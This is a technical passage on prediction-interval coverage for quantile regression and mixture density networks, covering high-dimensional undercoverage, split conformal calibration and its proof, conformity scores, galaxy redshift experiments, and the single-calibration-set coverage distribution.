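Bai and colleagues tested the theorem with 100 inputs and between 200 and 5,000 training points, at quantile levels from 0.5 to 0.98. They ran eight random problems for each combination and computed the coverage exactly. The learned quantiles consistently undercovered, by more at higher levels. Their coverage agreed very closely with the theorem's full formula, which requires solving a system of equations numerically. The simple approximation was accurate for almost all tested values of $d/n$ at $\tau=0.8$, but only for small $d/n$ at 0.9 and 0.95.

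Gibbs and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 300 training points. With one input, the 90% quantile covered the intended 90% of outcomes. Undercoverage was visible at 15 and 30 inputs, and with 90 inputs the quantile missed more than 20% of outcomes instead of 10%. The simple formula gives a miss rate of 22% for 90 inputs.

The shortfall is much worse when there are more input variables than training points. A linear model can then pass through every training point, which makes the pinball loss zero for every $\tau$. For symmetric noise and $d$ sufficiently larger than $n$, Bai and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to a plane that covers about half of new outcomes, even if the intended level was 95%. The plane is the same for every $\tau$, so an interval between two quantiles would have zero width.

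### Six real datasets and a wider network

On real data they compared a linear model with neural networks, all trained with the pinball loss at $\tau=0.9$. The datasets cover community crime rates, bike rentals, Tennessee schoolchildren's test results (Star) and three rounds of a US medical expenditure survey (MEPS). Each number is the percentage of test outcomes below the learned quantile, averaged over eight random splits.

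| Dataset | Inputs | Training points | Linear | Network, width 64 | Network, width 512 | Width 512, only last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Bike | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Star | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| MEPS 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| MEPS 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
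| MEPS 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

The linear column roughly matches the formula's predictions. Community has the most inputs relative to its size, one for every 16 data points, and the formula predicts 87.5% coverage. The observed coverage is 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across splits. On the other datasets the predicted shortfall is under one percentage point, too small to detect with that much variation.

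The networks do far worse, and the wider of the two does worse on every dataset. On Community, the network of width 512 has about 315,000 parameters for 1,599 training points, and its quantile meant to exceed 90% of outcomes exceeds only 63% of them. Training ran for a fixed 1,500 passes over the data, and stopping earlier would probably reduce the shortfall.

The last column shows that width alone isn't the cause. That network has the same 512 units per layer, but its hidden layers keep their random starting values. Its last layer still has 513 parameters, and the formula would put its coverage on Community at about 77%, well below the observed 88%. The number of parameters is therefore a poor substitute for $d$ in a network, and so is the number of inputs. MEPS 19 and MEPS 21 have the same inputs and nearly the same number of training points, yet the wide network's coverage differs by more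 than five points between them. Bai and colleagues offer no formula for networks, and the table shows only a tendency.

Even for linear models, the formula can underestimate coverage. Training the linear model on subsets of MEPS 20 varies $d/n$ on real inputs. With five training points per input, the model covered 87% of outcomes, while the formula gives 82%. Coverage was also 87% on artificial outcomes generated from a fitted linear model with normal noise, so nonlinearity doesn't explain the gap. The inputs are a likelier explanation, since survey answers are far from independent normal variables and probably overlap enough to act like fewer inputs.

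### From one quantile to an interval

The theorem concerns one upper quantile. A mirror-image result holds for lower quantiles, and Bai and colleagues say that they expect undercoverage for two-sided intervals too. The size follows by subtraction, because an outcome is inside the interval if it is below the upper endpoint and not below the lower one. For a 90% interval with ten observations per input, the upper endpoint has 90.5% of outcomes below it instead of 95%, and the lower endpoint has 9.5% instead of 5%. That leaves 81%. In general the coverage is about

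$$(1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac dn\right),$$

as long as $d/n$ is small and the two learned quantiles don't cross.

Gibbs and colleagues measured the coverage of two-sided 90% intervals on two real datasets, with 400 training points for Community and 200 for a set of online news articles. Ordinary quantile regression undercovered substantially as they added inputs. They then corrected it without holding out any data. The weights from a single fit show whether each point would be covered if it were left out, so one can estimate coverage on unseen points and adjust the regression until the estimate matches the target.

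One adjustment is to train at a higher level than the one wanted. Under Bai and colleagues' formula, the level that gives a true coverage of $\tau$ is $(\tau-\frac12\frac dn)/(1-\frac dn)$, which is 0.944 for $\tau=0.9$ and ten observations per input. With five, it is 1, so the level can't be raised any further. In simulations, Gibbs and colleagues also found that raising the level restored coverage only up to $d/n=0.1$. Adding a penalty on large slopes fixed this, and the resulting intervals were among the shortest with the right coverage. The theory behind these corrections assumes large samples from a linear model with normal inputs, so they have no finite-sample guarantee.

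An alternative, full conformal prediction, refits the regression with a guessed value for the new outcome included. It has a coverage guarantee, but *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* (2025) points out that it overcovers when there are many inputs, because many points lie exactly on the fitted plane.

### What carries over to density models

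A density model is also fitted to a finite sample, so its endpoints are too high at some inputs and too low at others. Whatever the training loss, these errors lower coverage on average if the true density is falling at the upper endpoint and rising at the lower one, because an endpoint that is too far in loses more coverage than one equally too far out gains. This condition normally holds at the 90% or 95% level. The exception is a distribution with a small outer peak. If the endpoint lies on the inner side of that peak, errors in its position raise the coverage.

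The coefficient $\tau-\frac12$ does not carry over, since it belongs to the pinball loss. For comparison, take the same linear problem with normal noise and fit a linear mean and a constant width by maximum likelihood, which amounts to a one-component MDN with no hidden layer. The fitted width is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, because the slopes have adapted to the training points. The error on new points is larger than the noise by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-d/n}$. A nominal 90% interval therefore covers

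$$P\!\left(|Z|\le1.645\left(1-\frac dn\right)\right),$$

where $Z$ is standard normal. At ten observations per input this is 86%, against 81% for the pair of quantile regressions. The density model loses less because every training point helps to determine its width, whereas a 95% quantile depends mainly on points near the edge. The advantage relies on the noise really being normal.

Capacity also affects MDNs, and the effect can be more extreme than in quantile regression. A one-component MDN that fits its training data exactly can collapse, and *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) traces this to the gradient. As the residuals go to zero, the only remaining gradient term lowers the predicted variance, and that term grows as the variance shrinks. An interval whose width has gone to zero covers almost no new outcomes, whereas an upper quantile that passes through every training point still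 covers about half.

In *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, Wu and Politis (2025) observed milder undercoverage. They used one network to estimate the mean of $y$ and another to estimate the mean of $y^2$, which together give a normal distribution at each input. In one simulation with 2,000 training points and normal noise, the nominal 95% intervals covered 91.6% when the networks' layers were 10 units wide and 88.7% when they were 50 units wide. With 10,000 points, coverage was 91.8% and 90.8%, respectively.

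In that simulation, intervals from the narrow networks averaged 4.27 in length, longer than the ideal 3.92. They missed because they were in the wrong place, or too short at some inputs and too long at others, so checking their average length would not have revealed the problem.

### Adding the estimation error to the interval

For a linear model with normal noise there is an exact remedy, which extends the t interval for the bell curve. Wu and Politis (2024), in *Deep Limit Model-free Prediction in Regression*, start from it:

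$$\hat w\cdot x\;\pm\;t_{\alpha/2,\,n-d}\;\hat\sigma\,\sqrt{1+x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x}.$$

$X$ is the table of training inputs, $\hat\sigma$ is the usual estimate of the noise level, which divides by $n-d$, and $t_{\alpha/2,\,n-d}$ is the upper cut-off of the t distribution. The term after the 1 replaces the $1/n$ in the bell curve's interval and accounts for the error of the fitted line at $x$, which grows as $x$ moves away from the training inputs. The interval has exactly nominal coverage at every $x$.

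A neural network has no such formula, so they estimate the effect of this error by simulation. An interval that Politis calls "pertinent" must account for this error as well as the noise. They use a conditional generative network, which turns an input and a random number into an outcome. They draw a simulated outcome from the trained network at every training input and train a new network on the simulated data. Then they subtract the new network's average prediction at $x$ from a fresh outcome drawn from the original network at $x$. After many repetitions, they add the quantiles of these differences to the original prediction to get the interval. The calibration bootstrap also refits to simulated data, but uses the results to adjust the nominal level.

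The 2025 paper tests this method on white wine ratings, with 195 training points and 3,763 test points. At the 95% level, the interval taken directly from the generative network had 82.4% coverage. The pertinent interval had 94.4% coverage and was 20% longer. On red wine the difference in coverage was much smaller, 93.7% against 94.2%. Both comparisons use a single split of the data, and Wu and Politis chose each method's settings by how close the coverage came to 95%, so the results probably make the methods look better than they are.

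The generative network's training is also a problem. It pairs each real outcome with a random number drawn independently of it and minimises the squared error. The number carries no information about the outcome, so with unlimited data the best network would ignore it and return the conditional average, with no spread. The spread in the trained network's output must therefore come from fitting the particular random numbers used in training. This may be why Wu and Politis saw intervals that were too wide after long training. In their simulations they stopped training once coverage on a validation set exceeded the nominal level, so part of the good coverage comes from that check rather than from the method's account of estimation error.

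Wu and Politis's 2025 method uses no random inputs. It trains a separate network for each of up to 200 thresholds to estimate the probability that the outcome is below that threshold, and picks endpoints that err toward a wider interval. In the simulation with 2,000 points, its 95% intervals covered 95.1% with narrow networks and 96.8% with wide ones, but the intervals from the wide networks were 5.95 long, about 50% longer than the ideal. A theorem guarantees that a slightly widened version has at least nominal coverage at every input, but it assumes that the networks have no error from finite data, which Wu and Politis concede is hardly achievable in practice.

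*Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to forecasting by constructing pertinent intervals for neural-network predictions of time series. The need to train a network again for every fake data set remains an obstacle. *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2026), which uses a recurrent network to forecast how much financial prices will fluctuate, rejects this repeated training as too computationally demanding and instead lengthens the intervals with a method inspired by conformal prediction.

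## A mixture density network with conformal calibration

The remedies so far assume normal noise or a large sample, or require training the network many times. Split conformal prediction needs one trained network and some labelled data kept out of training. It ranks the held-out points by how badly the network's predictions fit them and uses the ranking to set the size of new intervals. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

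### From a fitted network to a 90% interval

For an MDN the procedure has five steps:

1. Split the labelled data at random into a training set of $n$ points and a calibration set of $m$ points.
2. Train the MDN on the training set alone, then freeze it.
3. Give each calibration point a score, a number that is larger when the outcome fits the model's prediction worse.
4. Sort the $m$ scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the cut-off, where $k=\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
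5. For a new input $x$, report the set of all outcomes $y$ whose score is no larger than the cut-off.

A convenient score for an MDN is the level of the model's central interval that just reaches the outcome:

$$s(x,y)=|2F(y\mid x)-1|.$$

An outcome at the model's median scores 0. An outcome at its 5% or 95% quantile scores 0.9, because the central 90% interval ends there.

Suppose $m=19$ and the nominal level is 90%. Then $(m+1)(1-\alpha)=18$, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. If the three largest scores are 0.91, 0.96 and 0.99, the cut-off is 0.96, and the reported 90% interval at every new input is the model's central 96% interval, from its 2% quantile to its 98% quantile. Where the MDN predicts a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the model's own 90% interval is 6.71 to 13.29, and the reported interval is 5.89 to 14.11, which is 25% longer. Calibration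 can also shorten intervals. If the cut-off were 0.84, the reported interval would be the model's central 84% interval.

The t correction made a similar adjustment to the bell curve fitted to ten points, whose 95.7% interval was the right one to report as a 90% interval. That level came from a formula for normal data, whereas conformal calibration takes the level from 19 held-out outcomes, whatever their distribution.

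The procedure can't give a bounded interval if the calibration set is too small. With $m=8$, $k$ is 8.1 rounded up to 9, but there are only eight scores. The usual convention, as *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) notes, is to make the cut-off infinite, so the set contains every possible outcome. No finite cut-off guarantees 90% coverage in general, because the new outcome has one chance in nine of fitting worse than all eight calibration points. An interval that reached only as far as the worst of them would miss 11% of outcomes. A bounded interval therefore takes at least 9 calibration points at the 90% level, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

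### The proof by ranks

We assume that the $m$ calibration points and the new point are exchangeable and that no two scores are equal. Training used none of these points, so the same fixed function computes all $m+1$ scores, and they are exchangeable too. The rank $R$ of the new outcome's score is therefore equally likely to be any integer from 1 to $m+1$.

The new outcome is in the reported set exactly when $R\le k$. If its score is below the $k$-th smallest calibration score, at most $k-1$ calibration scores are smaller, so $R\le k$. If its score is above the cut-off, at least $k$ calibration scores are smaller, so $R\ge k+1$. The marginal coverage is therefore

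$$\Pr\{Y\in C(X)\}=\frac{k}{m+1},\qquad 1-\alpha\;\le\;\frac{k}{m+1}\;<\;1-\alpha+\frac1{m+1}.$$

The lower bound holds because $k$ is $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up, and the upper bound holds because rounding up adds less than one. With 19 calibration points the coverage is exactly 18/20. If scores can tie, the lower bound still holds, but the coverage may exceed the upper bound.

The "+1" in the formula for $k$ matters when $m$ is small. With ten calibration points, 90% of the calibration scores are at or below the ninth smallest, but using that score as the cut-off covers only 9/11, or 82%, of new outcomes. The formula selects the tenth smallest, which covers 10/11, or 91%.

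The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is. An MDN with random, untrained parameters would have the same coverage, though its intervals would probably be very long. Hulsman (2022) points out in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, an Oxford master's thesis, that the training data don't even have to come from the same source as the calibration data. But the calibration points and the new cases do have to be exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer holds if the predictor is applied to a population different from the one that supplied the calibration set.

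The calibration points also must not influence the model. Training points can't be used for calibration because the network has adapted to them, which makes their scores too small. The validation set for early stopping can't be used either. Even choosing between two finished models by their error on the calibration set voids the guarantee, which Angelopoulos and colleagues leave as an exercise for readers to show.

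Holding out calibration data leaves fewer points for training, so the model is likely to be worse and its intervals longer. Full conformal prediction avoids the split, but it requires refitting the model many times, which is impractical for a neural network.

### Scores for a density model

Every score gives the same marginal coverage, but the choice of score determines the shape of the set and how coverage varies across inputs.

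*Distributional conformal prediction* (2019) proposed the PIT-based score $|F(y\mid x)-\tfrac12|$, which is half the score above and ranks the points identically. This score gives the shortest intervals when the outcome's distribution is symmetric with a single peak. For skewed distributions, the paper replaces ½ with the midpoint between the cumulative probabilities at the two ends of the shortest interval. An MDN suits this kind of score because its cumulative distribution has a formula, as *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* notes. A model that only produces samples needs other scores.

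If the MDN's distribution is exactly right, the score $|2F-1|$ is uniform between 0 and 1 at every input. With a large calibration set, the cut-off is then close to 0.9, and the reported interval is close to the model's own 90% interval. *Conformal Prediction using Conditional Histograms* (2021), which uses a similar score, makes the same point and adds that calibration is necessary because real models are never exact. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) notes that one set of PIT-based scores works for every coverage level. The 19 scores in the example also give an 80% interval, with the 16th smallest as the cut-off. Quantile recalibration uses held-out PIT values to correct the whole predicted distribution.

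Conformalized quantile regression, by contrast, learns only the two quantiles needed for one coverage level. Its score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer learned endpoint, with a negative sign if the outcome is inside the interval, so calibration moves both endpoints by the same amount at every input. Calibrating an MDN with a PIT-based score widens the intervals more where the predicted distribution is wider.

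A PIT-based score always produces a single interval, even when the outcome has two likely values and nothing in between. Take the mixture from the first section, with a bump of weight 0.7 at 0 and a bump of weight 0.3 at 4, both of width 0.5:

| Outcome | Central interval that just reaches it | Highest-density set that just reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, top of the big bump | 30% | 0% |
| 2, middle of the gap | 40% | over 99.9% |
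| 4, top of the small bump | 70% | 56% |

The PIT-based score ranks an outcome in the gap as less surprising than one at the top of the small bump, because it measures only the outcome's distance from the median in probability.

The simplest score that can leave out the gap is the negative density, $-p(y\mid x)$. The reported set contains every outcome whose density is above a single cut-off used for all inputs. Diamant, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Deep Splines for Optimal and Efficient Prediction Sets*, note that if the density is exactly right, no other score gives a smaller average set size for the same marginal coverage. The score achieves this by undercovering the inputs where outcomes vary most.

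For example, suppose half of the inputs have normal outcomes with standard deviation 1, the other half have standard deviation 3, and the model is exactly right. A single density cut-off with 90% marginal coverage then covers 96% of outcomes in the steady half and 84% in the variable half. The average interval length is 6.27, only 5% shorter than the 6.58 for intervals that cover 90% in each half, and coverage is 12 points lower in the variable half than in the steady half.

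*CD-split and HPD-split* (Izbicki, Shimizu and Stern, 2021) studies two ways to keep the flexible shape without this imbalance. CD-split keeps the density as its score. For each input, it computes the density cut-off of the model's own $1-\alpha$ highest-density set, and it groups calibration points with similar cut-offs. A new input gets its calibrated cut-off from the calibration points in its own group, so the guarantee holds within each group as well as overall. A variant, CD-split+, groups inputs by the whole distribution of density values instead of one cut-off, which makes the grouping more stable.

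The user has to choose the number of groups. In Izbicki and colleagues' simulation with two-peaked outcomes, coverage at individual inputs came closest to 90% with about 50 groups and got worse with more, because each group then held too few calibration points. In a simulation where the noise was the same everywhere, one group was enough and every further division made the results worse.

HPD-split needs no groups. Its score is the level of the model's highest-density set that just reaches the outcome, as in the table's right-hand column. Izbicki and colleagues work with one minus this number, which is the model's probability of all outcomes that have no higher density than $y$:

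$$H(x,y)=\int_{\{y':\,p(y'\mid x)\le p(y\mid x)\}}p(y'\mid x)\,dy'.$$

If the density is correct, $H$ is uniform at every input, as the PIT is, so one cut-off works for all inputs. In the example with standard deviations 1 and 3, HPD-split would cover 90% in each half. As the data grow, the HPD-split set provably approaches the true highest-density set at nearly every input if the density estimate converges to the true density. CD-split has the same property if its groups also become finer. But with a finite sample, HPD-split guarantees only marginal coverage.

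Diamant and colleagues tested the negative density and the HPD score on standard benchmarks, using a network that outputs a density made of polynomial pieces instead of bell curves. As expected from the two-group example, the negative density gave the smallest sets on average, and the HPD score gave the best conditional coverage. On some datasets, the negative density's sets were nearly 50% smaller than those of the next best method.

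### Redshifts of bright and faint galaxies

Izbicki and colleagues applied these scores to an MDN that predicts the redshifts of galaxies. A galaxy's redshift indicates how far away it is, and astronomers often have to infer it from brightness measurements alone. The same measurements can fit two quite different redshifts, especially for faint galaxies. They used 74,950 galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, with 64,950 for training, 5,000 for calibration and 5,000 for testing. The MDN had three components and one hidden layer of 500 units, and the nominal level was 80%.

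HPD-split, CD-split+ and Dist-split all used this MDN. Dist-split builds its intervals from the cumulative distribution. Two other methods, Quantile-split and Reg-split, used random forests. Quantile-split is conformalized quantile regression. Reg-split scores an outcome by its distance from a single predicted value, so all its intervals have the same length.

| Method | Coverage, bright | Coverage, faint | Average size, bright | Average size, faint |
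|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD-split | 80.0% | 78.8% | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| CD-split+ | 79.5% | 79.2% | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| Dist-split | 80.2% | 74.6% | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| Quantile-split | 80.8% | 75.4% | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| Reg-split | 80.7% | 65.8% | 0.044 | 0.045 |

All five methods have the same marginal guarantee, and all five have close to 80% coverage on bright galaxies, which make up most of the test set. They differ on the faint ones. Reg-split's intervals are about as long for faint galaxies as for bright ones, and they miss the true value for a third of the faint galaxies.

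The comparison between HPD-split and Dist-split is the most informative, because they use the same fitted network and differ only in the score. If the MDN had been exactly right, both would have covered about 80% of faint galaxies. Dist-split covered 74.6%, nearly three standard errors below that, so the network's distributions for faint galaxies were somewhat wrong, and the HPD score was less sensitive to the error. The standard errors imply only about 500 faint test galaxies, so the four-point gap between the two methods is suggestive but not conclusive.

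The density-based sets were no smaller on average than Dist-split's intervals, but they had a more sensible shape. In the faint examples that Izbicki and colleagues plotted, the true redshift was near 0.25 or 0.75 and never near 0.5, yet the single intervals often included the values in between. A set in several pieces is harder to explain to a user than an interval. An MDN limits this problem because a set from three components has at most three pieces. *Smoothing-Based Conformal Prediction for Balancing Efficiency and Interpretability* (2025) proposes a smoothed version of CD-split to make the sets easier to interpret.

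### What a poor density costs

Calibration corrects coverage but not the density, so a poor density can still produce intervals that are much too long. For example, the bell curve fitted to two narrow bumps at −1 and +1 gave a 90% interval that covered nearly all outcomes. With a large calibration set, the cut-off for the PIT-based score would settle at 0.74, and the reported interval would run from about −1.13 to 1.13 and cover 90%. That is about a third shorter than before, but still 3.4 times as long as the true highest-density set, and most of it lies in the nearly empty gap between the bumps. Neither a PIT-based nor a highest-density score can exclude the gap, because the fitted curve peaks there.

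Conformal calibration makes an error at some inputs affect the intervals at all of them. Suppose that an MDN is right at half of the inputs and predicts widths half as large as they should be at the other half. Calibration then replaces the model's 90% interval with its 99.1% interval. Coverage is 99% where the model is right and 81% where it is too narrow. The average interval is 19% longer than it would be with the true distribution, and the extra length is at the inputs where the model was already right.

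Raising the level like this also makes the result depend on the tails of the model's distribution, where few training points constrain it. For example, an MDN might give weight 0.99 to a normal component with standard deviation 1 and weight 0.01 to one with standard deviation 10, both centred at 0. Its 96% interval is ±2.1 and its 99% interval is ±3.0, but its 99.5% interval is ±6.7. If calibration has to use levels this high, one or two calibration points can determine whether the reported interval is about 6 or 13 units long.

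If the model is so overconfident that many outcomes lie more than about eight predicted widths from the centre, double-precision arithmetic rounds the upper PIT values to exactly 1. If this happens to more than a tenth of the calibration points, the cut-off for a 90% interval is 1 and the interval is unbounded. A network with collapsed components could fail in this way.

Density scores have a similar weakness. In *Flexible Conformal Highest Predictive Conditional Density Sets*, Sampson and Chan (2025) subtract the model's own highest-density cut-off at each input from the density at the outcome, and calibrate the difference. This avoids the integral in HPD-split. If the uncalibrated sets undercover, calibration lowers the density cut-off by the same amount everywhere. At inputs where the predicted density is low, this can push the cut-off below zero, so the set includes every outcome. Sampson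 and Chan call the problem rare and didn't encounter it in their experiments. They suggest multiplying the cut-off by a factor instead of subtracting a constant.

They also repeated the redshift task at the 80% level, and the results show how much the density estimate matters. For HPD-split they used FlexCode, a density estimator that builds the curve from waves and doesn't assume bell curves. It was too slow to train on all the data, so they trained it on 15,000 galaxies. Its uncalibrated sets covered 94% of test galaxies and had an average size of 0.332. Calibration reduced the coverage to 79.8% and the average size to 0.189, which is still more than three times the size that Izbicki and colleagues obtained with HPD-split on an MDN. The coverage was also uneven, at 86.5% for galaxies brighter than the median and 73.2% for the fainter half.

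Sampson and Chan's own method, with a Gaussian mixture trained on 64,950 galaxies, covered 79.9% and 79.6% of the two halves, and its prediction sets had an average size of 0.107. The comparison does not separate the effects of the score, the estimator and the number of training points. But they say HPD-split gives similar results when it uses the same density estimator, so most of the difference probably comes from the density estimate.

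Calibration can make coverage at individual inputs slightly worse. In Sampson and Chan's simulation of a two-peaked outcome, the coverage of FlexCode's uncalibrated 90% sets at individual inputs differed from 90% by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Calibrating the sets with HPD-split brought marginal coverage from 92.5% to 90.0%, but the average deviation rose to 6.3 points.

Izbicki and colleagues found in their simulations that density estimates with a lower loss generally led to smaller sets and better conditional coverage. They advise choosing the estimator with the smallest estimated loss. To keep the coverage guarantee, one has to choose it without using the calibration set.

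### Coverage for one calibration set

The guarantee is for coverage averaged over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. But people usually calibrate once and use the same cut-off for thousands of new cases, so they care about the coverage of that cut-off, which may be above or below 90%.

Its distribution has an exact form if the data are independent draws and the scores don't tie. Let $G$ be the cumulative distribution of the frozen model's scores on new data. The values $G(S_1),\dots,G(S_m)$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage of the cut-off $S_{(k)}$ is the share of new scores at or below it, which is $G(S_{(k)})$, the $k$-th smallest of $m$ uniform numbers. That quantity has a Beta distribution:

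$$\text{coverage}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\;m+1-k).$$

Its mean is $k/(m+1)$, which agrees with the rank argument, and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/(m+2)}$. The result predates conformal prediction, and Hulsman traces it to the statistician Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 derived the distribution of the coverage of an interval between two ranked observations. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that exchangeability alone is not enough for this result, because the empirical distribution of the calibration scores need not approach the true distribution when the data are dependent.

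For a 90% nominal level:

| Calibration points | Score used as cut-off | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Calibration sets with coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 19 | 18th | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181st | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 0.9 points | almost none |

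In the example with 19 calibration points, the 18th smallest score would be 0.96 or more in about one calibration set in six, even if the MDN were exactly right. The reported interval would then be longer than necessary and cover at least 96% of outcomes. A cut-off of 0.96 from so few points is therefore weak evidence that the model's intervals are too short.

CD-split's coverage varies in the same way within its groups. With about 100 calibration points per group, the coverage in each group typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

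Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that the usual guarantee misleads clinicians. It is often praised because it holds for calibration sets of any size, which is appealing in medicine, where labelled data are scarce. But it holds only on average over many fresh calibration sets. A hospital would calibrate once, or rarely, and then use the tool on many patients, so an unlucky calibration set would affect all of them.

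To demonstrate this, Kladny and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue in nine classes. They calibrated it many times on small sets of held-out images and measured the coverage of each calibration on a separate test set. Average coverage exceeded the nominal 90%, as the theory requires, but with ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations had coverage below 85%. The shortfall disappeared only with 200 images.

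The Beta distribution predicts almost exactly this result. With $m=10$ the cut-off is the largest score, and the chance that its coverage is below 85% is $0.85^{10}$, or 19.7%. The experiment therefore confirms known theory and doesn't reveal a flaw in the method. The critique is right about what people infer from the word "guarantee", and it applies equally to an MDN because the proof is the same for any model.

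Kladny and colleagues recommend a guarantee that holds for a single calibration set with high probability. For a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, the coverage of the calibrated set is at least $1-\alpha-\varepsilon$, except with probability at most

$$\delta=\Pr\big\{\mathrm{Bin}(m,\alpha+\varepsilon)\le\lfloor\alpha(m+1)\rfloor-1\big\},$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(m,p)$ is the number of successes in $m$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $p$. To see why, imagine the ideal cut-off with coverage exactly $1-\alpha-\varepsilon$. Each calibration score exceeds it with probability $\alpha+\varepsilon$. The calibrated cut-off is below the ideal one only if at least $k$ calibration scores are below it, which leaves at most $m-k=\lfloor\alpha(m+1)\rfloor-1$ scores above.

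In the example with 19 calibration points and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta$ is 8.3%, so one can be about 92% confident that the reported 90% interval covers at least 80% of new outcomes. With 100 points, one can be 94.5% confident that it covers at least 85%. Kladny and colleagues concede that this guarantee becomes useful only with large calibration sets, which may be costly or unattainable in medicine.

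A higher cut-off reduces the chance that coverage from a single calibration set falls below the target, but it makes the intervals longer. Hulsman gives the rule for a tolerance region, a set that covers at least a stated share of outcomes with a stated confidence. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence and 100 calibration points, the cut-off is the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, and the average coverage rises to 95%. With 1,000 points it is the 916th instead of the 901st, and the average coverage is 91.5%. At least 29 calibration points are necessary, because with fewer, even using the largest score as the cut-off leaves more than a 5% chance of covering less than 90% of outcomes.

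## Mixture density networks on 57 tabular datasets

Conformal calibration takes labelled data away from training, so it matters how far off an MDN's distributions usually are without it. The broadest evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, in which Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) trained networks on 57 public tabular benchmark datasets: 27 from OpenML, 18 from the AutoML repository and 12 from the UCI repository. The training sets had between 135 and 50,000 rows and between 3 and 3,611 inputs.

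The experiments used five random splits of each dataset, with 65% of the rows for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing. The MDN had three components and three hidden layers of 100 units. Training ended when the validation loss stopped improving.

They trained one version on the negative log-likelihood and another on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are independent draws from the predicted distribution and $y$ is the outcome, then

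$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb E|Y_1-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|Y_1-Y_2|.$$

The first term is the average distance between the prediction and the outcome. The second term ensures that the true distribution has the lowest expected score, as with the negative log-likelihood. Without it, the best prediction would be a single point, the median. The CRPS is measured in the units of the outcome and penalises a distant miss much less than the negative log-likelihood does.

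A third network predicted 64 quantiles instead of a density, using the pinball loss.

### Calibration error

To measure calibration, Dheur and Ben Taieb compute the PIT value $u_i$ of every test outcome and compare the share of values at or below each level $\tau_j$ with $\tau_j$ itself. The calibration error is the average gap over $J$ evenly spaced levels:

$$\text{calibration error}=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big|\tau_j-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1(u_i\le\tau_j)\Big|,$$

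where $N$ is the number of test outcomes and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose ten test outcomes have the PIT values 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.35, 0.60, 0.85, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99. The shares of these values at or below the levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The gaps between shares and levels are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and their mean, the calibration error, is 0.12. The model is overconfident because its central 80% interval, between the levels 0.1 and 0.9, contains only four of the ten outcomes.

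Calibration errors look small even when intervals are badly wrong. If the true distributions are normal and the model has the right centres but multiplies every width by $c$, the calibration error with unlimited test data is $\left|\tfrac14-\tfrac1\pi\arctan c\right|$.

| Predicted width, relative to the true one | Coverage of the 90% interval | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.102 |
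| 0.8 | 81% | 0.035 |
| 0.95 | 88% | 0.008 |
| 1.25 | 96% | 0.035 |

Widths that are 20% too small give the same error as widths that are 25% too large, so the error doesn't show whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide.

Even a perfect model has a positive calibration error on a finite test set, because the observed shares vary by chance. This error averages about $0.31/\sqrt N$ for $N$ test rows, which is 0.004 for 5,000 rows and 0.07 for the roughly 21 test rows in the smallest dataset.

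### How many of the networks were miscalibrated

To allow for this, Dheur and Ben Taieb simulated the average error of a perfectly calibrated model 10,000 times for each dataset, using uniform PIT values in place of real ones. The p-value is the share of simulations with an error at least as large as the network's. They report that the MDN trained on likelihood generally had a high calibration error, though it varied a lot between datasets, and that the p-value was zero for most datasets.

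They then say that the test rejected calibration for 11 of the 57 datasets, at a threshold of 0.01 with Holm's correction for multiple tests. This is incompatible with most of the datasets having a p-value of zero. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.01/57, or 0.000175, and the later ones with gradually looser thresholds, so a p-value of zero always leads to rejection. If most of the 57 datasets had one, the test must have rejected calibration for at least 29.

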